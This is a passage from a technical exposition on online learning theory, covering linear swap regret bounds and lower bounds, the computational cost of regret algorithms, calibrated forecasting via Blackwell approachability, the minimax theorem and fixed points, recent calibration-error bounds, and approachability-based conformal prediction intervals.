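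where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Since a = φ(0) is in K, its length is at most √d, so F is at most √(3d). The product of B and F is therefore of order d, and the regret is O(d√T).

If K is not symmetric, we can shift it to contain the origin and put the convex hull of K and −K into John's position instead. Dividing any map in Φ by 3 gives a map from this hull to itself, so F grows by at most a factor of 3.

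Reaching average regret ε thus takes on the order of d²/ε² rounds, compared with d⁸/ε² under the earlier bound. For d = 10 the ratio is a million, ignoring constants. Part of the gap comes from the step size in the earlier proof. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a better step size would lower the earlier bound on total regret to order d³√T.

Finding John's position can take a lot of computation. If K is a polytope with an explicit list of sides or corners, convex optimisation finds it in polynomial time, but if the learner can only query K, no efficient method is available. The learner has to find the position only once, and Anagnostides and colleagues don't include this step in the running time they give for their algorithm. *Isotropic position*, in which a random point of K has mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, takes less computation and can be found in polynomial time.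 B is then of order d and F of order d^(3/2), so the regret bound becomes O(d^(5/2)√T).

### A matching lower bound

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that the factor d is unavoidable for some sets. Their example is the symmetric set K of pairs (x,y), where the absolute values of x's d coordinates add up to at most 1 and each of y's d coordinates lies between −1 and 1. If T is at least of order d⁴, an opponent can force expected linear swap regret of order d√T on K.

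The opponent uses the payoffs for x to make the learner shift its weight from one coordinate to the next. It divides the game into d stages. In stage k, coordinate k has payoff 1, later coordinates have payoff 1/2 and earlier ones have payoff 0. If the learner does not follow these changes, its regret from the payoffs for x alone is at least d√T. Otherwise, it puts substantial weight on a constant fraction of the d coordinates, for on the order of T/d rounds each.

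The payoffs for y are random. In each round the opponent picks two coordinates of y and assigns a payoff of 1/2 to one and −1/2 to the other, so every choice of y has an expected payoff of zero. But a linear map can make y depend on x, so it can use the better sign for each pair of coordinates of x and y. This gives on the order of d² separate sums of coin tosses, each with about T/d² nonzero terms and so a typical size of √T/d. Choosing the signs in hindsight therefore gives a total payoff of about d√T.

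So a map can gain more when the learner's x varies more. By contrast, Blum and Mansour's method has swap regret of order √(dT ln d) for mixed actions over d choices, so linear swap regret is harder to minimize on general convex sets than on mixed actions.

### Work per round

The fixed-point template also achieves d√T, up to logarithmic factors, if the rule over Φ is a continuous version of exponential weights. In terms of rounds, then, the response-based strategy has no real advantage. The difference is in computation:

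| Method | Work in each round | Linear swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point template with exponential weights over Φ | choose a map from Φ, which can take exponential time; solve d linear equations | d√T, up to logarithms |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | run the ellipsoid method over maps, up to order d⁸T² times; find one fixed point | d⁴√T |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | solve one game between x and ℓ; find one best reply | d√T, after the change of coordinates |

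The d⁸T² count is a worst-case bound, but it suggests why the earlier algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. As with Blackwell's strategy, the response-based learner needs only approximate solutions of the game, provided the errors for U/t shrink like 1/t. It can find one by running two rules with low external regret against each other. Successive games differ little, so each solution may be a good starting point for the next, although nobody has proved that this speeds up the computation.

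If K is an explicit polytope, the template is also efficient, because the learner can optimise over Φ directly. The response-based strategy matters most for sets with no short list of sides or corners, such as the polytope of spanning trees of a graph.

### Nonlinear maps and open questions

The method extends to the k-dimensional families of maps φ(x) = Mm(x) from the previous section, where m(x) lists features of x. The vector payoff then contains the products of ℓ(i) with the entries of m(x). It is not linear in x, so the minimax theorem does not apply if the learner plays single points. Anagnostides and colleagues instead let the learner play a probability distribution over K, as with expected fixed points. The scalar payoff is linear in the distribution, and the same proof works. Distributions over K are much more complicated than points of K, so they leave open when a learner can solve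 this game efficiently with only query access to K.

Work from 2025 had shown that a learner whose average payoff table approaches S is safe from manipulation by an opponent who plans ahead. Bringing the table's distance from S to zero therefore both protects the learner and controls the regret for linear or nonlinear maps.

It is not known whether an efficient change of coordinates can preserve the bound d√T when K is available only through queries. The lower bound also does not rule out a better guarantee when T is below order d⁴, and the swap-regret algorithms of 2023 that use neither maps nor fixed points might lead to one. No known lower bound matches the new guarantees for nonlinear maps.

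## Calibrated forecasts by approachability, minimax and fixed points

A learner's forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain can only be tested over many days. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a forecast of 70 percent, and likewise for every other forecast. In the 1990s Foster and Vohra proved that a learner can guarantee calibration even if an opponent chooses the weather. Approachability, the minimax theorem and fixed-point theorems each lead to a proof.

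### Measuring calibration

In each round the learner announces a forecast p_t between 0 and 1, and the opponent, without seeing it, chooses the outcome x_t, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. For each forecast p, let n(p) be the number of rounds with that forecast. The gap G(p) is the number of rainy rounds among them minus p·n(p), the number there should have been. The calibration error is the sum of the sizes |G(p)| over all forecasts. Here is an example with 100 days:

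| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | −3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | −2 |

The calibration error is 19, or 0.19 per day.

Calibrated forecasts need not be accurate. In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) give the example of rain throughout the first half of a period and none in the second half. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who announces 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2021) explain in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that a traveller who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 70 percent can apply the same rule in every city with calibrated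 forecasts.

An opponent can force an average calibration error of at least 1/2 on any learner who does not randomise. The opponent works out the next forecast and makes it rain exactly when that forecast is below 1/2. Forecasts below 1/2 are then always too low by more than 1/2, and all other forecasts are too high by at least 1/2, so the errors for a given forecast never cancel. A learner who always forecasts 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2 against any opponent. Randomising helps because the opponent then knows only the probabilities of the forecasts.

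### Foster's proof by approachability

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, divides [0,1] into m intervals of equal width and lets the learner announce only their midpoints. With m = 5, these are the forecasts in the table. The vector payoff has two coordinates for each interval, a deficit and an excess. If the learner announces the midpoint of interval i and the outcome is x, these two coordinates are

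deficit = (i − 1)/m − x and excess = x − i/m,

and all the others are zero. The average deficit for interval i is the distance by which the observed frequency lies below the interval, multiplied by the share of rounds with that forecast. The average excess measures the distance above the interval in the same way. The target is the set of vectors with no positive entry, as for regrets.

If the average payoff is in the target, every observed frequency lies in its own interval and so is within 1/(2m) of the forecast. In general, the average calibration error is 1/(2m) plus the sum over all intervals of the larger of each interval's two averages. In the table, the first three forecasts have excesses of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and the last two have deficits of 0.01 each. Adding these to 1/(2m) = 0.1 gives 0.19 again.

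The response condition holds because a learner who knew the probability of rain would announce the midpoint of the interval that contains it. Foster instead gives the forcing action directly, which avoids the minimax theorem. If some interval has neither a positive deficit nor a positive excess, the learner announces its midpoint. Otherwise, every interval has one of the two. The lowest interval cannot have a deficit and the highest cannot have an excess, so somewhere an interval with an excess E lies directly below an interval with a deficit D. The learner announces

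- the lower midpoint with probability D/(D + E),
- the upper midpoint with probability E/(D + E).

(The formula printed in Foster's paper shifts one index, but the proof there gives these probabilities.) Let b be the boundary between the two intervals. The lower forecast contributes E(x − b) to the scalar payoff and the upper one D(b − x), so the expected scalar payoff is

(D·E(x − b) + E·D(b − x))/(D + E) = 0

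whether or not it rains.

In the table, the neighbours are 0.5, with E = 0.03, and 0.7, with D = 0.01. The learner announces 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 0.7 with probability 3/4. If it rains, the scalar payoff is 1/4 · 0.03 · 0.4 − 3/4 · 0.01 · 0.4 = 0. Foster remarks that this randomisation hides only the last digit of the forecast.

Each payoff vector has a squared length below 2, so the expected distance from the target after T rounds is at most √(2/T). At most m of the coordinates are positive, one per interval, and their sum is at most √m times the distance. Therefore

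expected average calibration error ≤ 1/(2m) + √(2m/T).

With a million rounds and m = 80, this is about 0.019. More intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The two balance when m is of order T^(1/3), which gives a total calibration error of order T^(2/3). For a fixed grid, the second term shrinks like 1/√T, and *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) proves that this rate cannot be improved in general.

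Carvajal's *Statistical Calibration* (2009) shortens the proof by using a specialised form of Blackwell's theorem, and Mannor and Stoltz's *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2009) uses approachability to extend it to events with any finite number of outcomes.

### Hart's proof by the minimax theorem

Foster and Vohra had trouble publishing their theorem because journals replied that it "cannot be true". Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) gives a short proof that dates from a 1995 lecture. The proof treats all T rounds as a single zero-sum game. A pure strategy of the learner assigns to every possible history a forecast from the grid 1/(2N), 3/(2N), …, (2N − 1)/(2N), and a pure strategy of the opponent assigns an outcome to every history. The payoff is the average calibration error after T rounds, which the learner wants to keep small. Both players have finitely many pure strategies, so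 von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and it is enough to show that the learner has a good reply to each mixed strategy of the opponent.

If the learner knows the opponent's mixed strategy, it can compute the probability of rain after each history and announce the nearest grid point. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error, and the rest comes from chance. If the learner uses a forecast n times, the number of rainy rounds differs from the sum of their probabilities by about √n/2 at most. Over N forecasts and T rounds, these differences add up to at most √(NT)/2 in expectation, or √(N/T)/2 per round. This is at most 1/(2N) when T ≥ N³, so the expected average error is at most 1/N. By the minimax theorem, the learner has a single mixed strategy that guarantees the same bound against every opponent. For example, 1,000 rounds are enough for an expected error of at most 0.1.

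The proof does not provide a practical procedure, and Hart notes that it shows only existence. The learner could find the mixed strategy by solving a linear program with one unknown for each plan, but there are far too many plans. Even if forecasts depend only on past weather, there are N^(2^T − 1) plans, which is ten million for N = 10 and T = 3. For T = 1,000, the exponent alone has 302 digits. The same limitation applies to Foster and Hart's minimax proof in *Calibeating* (2022), which shows that forecasts can be calibrated and also have a lower average squared error than another forecaster's, by the amount of that forecaster's calibration error.

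In *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022) turn the minimax argument into an algorithm that solves a small game in each round. The learner keeps running totals of d losses, gives exponentially more weight to losses with larger totals, and plays a minimax action for the weighted sum. If losses lie between −1 and 1, the largest average loss after T rounds is at most 4√(ln d/T) above what the learner could have ensured by moving second in every round, even if the game changes from round to round. They use this algorithm to calibrate forecasts within many overlapping groups of people at once.

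### Forecast hedging

Foster and Hart's 2021 paper derives several forms of calibration from one inequality. Let the learner track the sum of the squared gaps G(p)². If it announces c and the outcome is x, the sum changes by

2G(c)(x − c) + (x − c)².

As in Blackwell's proof, the last term is negligible in the long run, so the learner wants G(c)(x − c) to be at most zero for both outcomes, at least on average. This is called *forecast hedging*, because new errors then tend to offset old ones. The condition is Blackwell's inequality with the origin as the target and a vector payoff that lists the signed errors for each forecast.

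**Random forecasts.** On the grid 0, 1/N, …, 1, the gap at 0 cannot be negative and the gap at 1 cannot be positive. So unless some gap is zero, there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a positive gap and the higher has a negative gap. The learner picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps. In the table, the gaps at 0.5 and 0.7 are 6 and −3, so the learner announces 0.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.7 with probability 2/3.

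The expected value of G(c)(x − c) is then 0.4 whether or not it rains. It is not zero because the two forecasts are 0.2 apart, and a finer grid makes the value smaller. Foster's mixture gives zero because Foster measures both errors from the shared boundary, 0.6. Foster and Hart prove that if the learner uses G(c)/n(c) in place of G(c), the average calibration error is at most 1/(2N) in the long run. No rule can do better on this grid, because an opponent can make it rain with probability 1/(2N) every day.

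With more than two outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities and the gap at a grid point c is a vector G(c), so the learner can't look for neighbouring grid points whose gaps have opposite signs. Instead, it finds the mixture by solving a zero-sum game in which it picks a grid point c, the opponent picks an outcome x, and the opponent's payoff is ⟨G(c), x − c⟩ − δ‖G(c)‖, where every possible forecast lies within δ of a grid point. If the learner knew the opponent's mixture, it could choose the grid point nearest to the mixture's mean, which would make the expected payoff at most zero. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of grid points therefore keeps the expected payoff at most zero for every outcome, and the learner can find it with a linear program.

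**Deterministic forecasts.** A learner can forecast without randomising under a weaker definition of calibration. The usual calibration error is very sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. If half of the T days are rainy and the learner always announces 1/2, the error is zero. Ji and Gu (2026) point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that if the learner changes each forecast by a different tiny amount, every forecast occurs only once and the error jumps to about T/2.

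Foster and Hart therefore replace exact forecasts with overlapping bins. A forecast c contributes a fraction w_i(c) of its error to bin i. The fractions add up to 1 and change continuously with c. Forecasts are *continuously calibrated* if the average error tends to zero for every such system of bins. Let g_i be the total gap in bin i, and let φ(c) be the sum of w_i(c)g_i over all bins. The learner now needs a single forecast c with

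⟨φ(c), x − c⟩ ≤ 0 for every outcome x.

For yes-or-no events, this is easy. The learner can announce 0 if φ(0) ≤ 0 and 1 if φ(1) ≥ 0. Otherwise φ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it has a zero in between, which the learner can approximate by repeatedly halving the interval.

When there are more outcomes, Foster and Hart use Brouwer's theorem. Let C be the set of possible forecasts. The map that sends each c in C to the projection of c + φ(c) onto C is continuous, so it has a fixed point c. Applying the projection inequality from the first section to c + φ(c) and its projection c gives the inequality above. The sum of the squared gaps grows by at most a constant per round, so each average gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

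With continuous bins, the opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2 no longer defeats the learner. Almost all forecasts end up close to 1/2, some just below and some just above. If each forecast value has its own bin, there is too much rain in the bin for 0.499 and too little in the bin for 0.501. Continuous bins combine the two forecasts, so the errors cancel.

| Method | Forecast | What the learner needs | Form of calibration |
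|---|---|---|---|
| Foster 1999 | random, between two neighbours | a formula in each round | exact forecasts |
| Hart | random | the minimax theorem once, for the whole game, with no practical procedure | exact forecasts |
| Forecast hedging with a minimax step | random | a formula for yes-or-no events, otherwise a linear program in each round | exact forecasts |
| Forecast hedging with a fixed point | deterministic | halving for yes-or-no events, otherwise a Brouwer fixed point in each round | continuous bins |

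### From calibration to equilibrium

When players best-reply to calibrated forecasts, as in Foster and Vohra's 1997 procedure, their play leads to correlated equilibria because their internal regret stays small. In the rounds where the forecast is c, a player chooses a best reply to c, and the others' play has frequencies close to c, so switching to another action would gain almost nothing.

Conversely, a learner can calibrate its forecasts by using the stationary distributions that keep swap regret low. Suppose its payoff in each round is −(x − p)². The best replacement for a forecast p is the observed frequency ρ on the n(p) rounds with that forecast, and switching to it gains n(p)(ρ − p)². The swap regret, 3.65 in the table, is therefore the sum of n(p)(ρ − p)² over all forecasts, which is a squared version of the calibration error.

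Deterministic forecasts stay calibrated even when the learner reveals them before anyone acts, which leads to a stronger result in games. Foster and Hart suppose all players see the same continuously calibrated forecast of everyone's play, and each responds with a nearly best reply that depends continuously on the forecast. Play is then close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round. Calibration requires the forecast c to be close to the players' joint reply β(c), so c is nearly a fixed point of β. Since approximate Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, the fixed-point step must sometimes be hard too.

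### Efficient algorithms and the best rates

Abernethy and colleagues used their equivalence between approachability and online linear optimisation to derive an efficient calibration algorithm. Its running time grows like log(1/ε) for an average error of ε, whereas earlier algorithms took time polynomial in 1/ε. It is this fast because each round changes the errors of only one forecast, and the learner can find two neighbouring forecasts with opposite errors by repeatedly halving the range. With 1,000 possible forecasts, this takes about 10 comparisons. In *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, Okoroafor, Sun and Kleinberg use approachability to calibrate an existing model's predictions without increasing its loss much.

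Nobody knows the smallest calibration error a learner can guarantee. The upper bound T^(2/3) stood for more than two decades. Independent coin tosses give the lower bound √T, which Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant improved to T^0.528 in 2021. Dagan and colleagues raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, with an opponent who ignores the learner's forecasts. They also proved an upper bound of T^(2/3 − ε) for some unspecified ε > 0. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3:

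T^0.54389 ≤ best guaranteed calibration error ≤ T^0.662942288, up to constant factors.

For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 1,800 and 9,500, while T^(2/3) is 10,000.

The new upper bounds depend on the learner correcting old errors. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 0.7. If the opponent now sets the probability of rain to 0.5, a learner who forecasts 0.7 expects to reduce that excess. More generally, the learner can reduce an excess of rain at forecasts above the current probability and a shortage at forecasts below it.

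Dagan and colleagues model this as a game on a row of n cells. In each round, the first player chooses an empty cell. The second player writes a plus or minus sign in it, and may first delete any minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right. The first player wants many signs to remain. Dai and Fishelson prove that if the second player can always keep the number of signs after t rounds below a constant times n^α t^β, with ε = 1 − α − β > 0, then the learner can guarantee a calibration error of order T^((2 + ε)/(3 + 2ε)). Their strategy for the second player achieves ε ≈ 0.034.

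Like Hart's proof, these arguments first assume that the learner knows the probability of rain and then use the minimax theorem to remove this assumption, so they do not give an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) replaces the minimax step with approachability. In each round, the learner estimates the probability of rain, passes the estimate to the procedure of Dagan and colleagues, and uses a Blackwell-style correction to control the accumulated estimation errors. The total running time is of order T^(7/2) log T, which is polynomial but more than 10²¹ steps for a million rounds.

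For smoothed calibration, the optimal order is known. The *smooth calibration error* is the largest value of

f(p_1)(x_1 − p_1) + … + f(p_T)(x_T − p_T)

over all functions f with values between −1 and 1 that change by at most |p − p′| between forecasts p and p′. Qiao and Letian Zheng had proved in 2024 that the best guarantee lies between T^(1/3) and √T, up to constants. In November 2026 Ji and Gu proved that it is of order √T, with an explicit lower bound of 9√T/155.

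Coin tosses do not prove this lower bound, because a learner can cancel the accumulated error with slightly biased forecasts that add almost no error of their own. Ji and Gu's opponent makes such corrections add more error. If it has rained S more times than forecast, the opponent sets the next probability of rain to 1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3. To reduce a positive S, the learner must forecast above this probability, which is already above 1/2. High forecasts then become too high and low ones too low, and the function f(p) = 1/2 − p detects this pattern. If the learner does not correct, S eventually reaches r or −r. The opponent then makes it rain every time (at r) or never (at −r) until the end, so the error cannot shrink.

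A deterministic rule from 2025 by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and co-authors always produces forecasts close to a perfectly calibrated sequence. Over T rounds, the absolute differences between the two sequences add up to at most 2√T + 1, or about 0.002 per round after a million rounds.

### Prediction intervals

In October 2025, *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* applied these tools to interval forecasts of an unknown number. The learner wants short intervals that contain the outcome, say, 90 percent of the time. It starts with a prediction rule and the sizes of n past errors. In each round it chooses a level a, and the interval extends on both sides of the prediction by the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest past error. With nine past errors and a = 0.1, this is the largest of the nine. If old and new errors are equally likely to come in any order, the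 next error exceeds all nine with probability 1/10, so the interval contains the outcome 90 percent of the time.

If the data can be arbitrary, the problem becomes a repeated game. Only the levels 0, 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 give different intervals, from the widest possible to the empty one. The outcome affects the game only through b, the smallest level whose interval misses it. So the learner picks a level a, the opponent picks b, and the interval misses exactly when b ≤ a. The vector payoff records whether the interval missed and how long it was.

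The learner can reach 90 percent coverage without any useful forecast by announcing the widest interval in nine rounds out of ten and the empty one in the tenth. For arbitrary data, no rule can guarantee a much shorter average length. The paper therefore uses *opportunistic approachability*, which Andrey Bernstein, Shie Mannor and Nahum Shimkin introduced in 2014. The learner makes calibrated forecasts of the opponent's next action and plays a good reply to each forecast. If the opponent's mixed actions stay within a limited set, the average payoff approaches a smaller target, even though the learner does not know the set in advance. The share of intervals that contain the outcome tends to 90 percent for any data, and the guaranteed length is shorter when the data are more regular.
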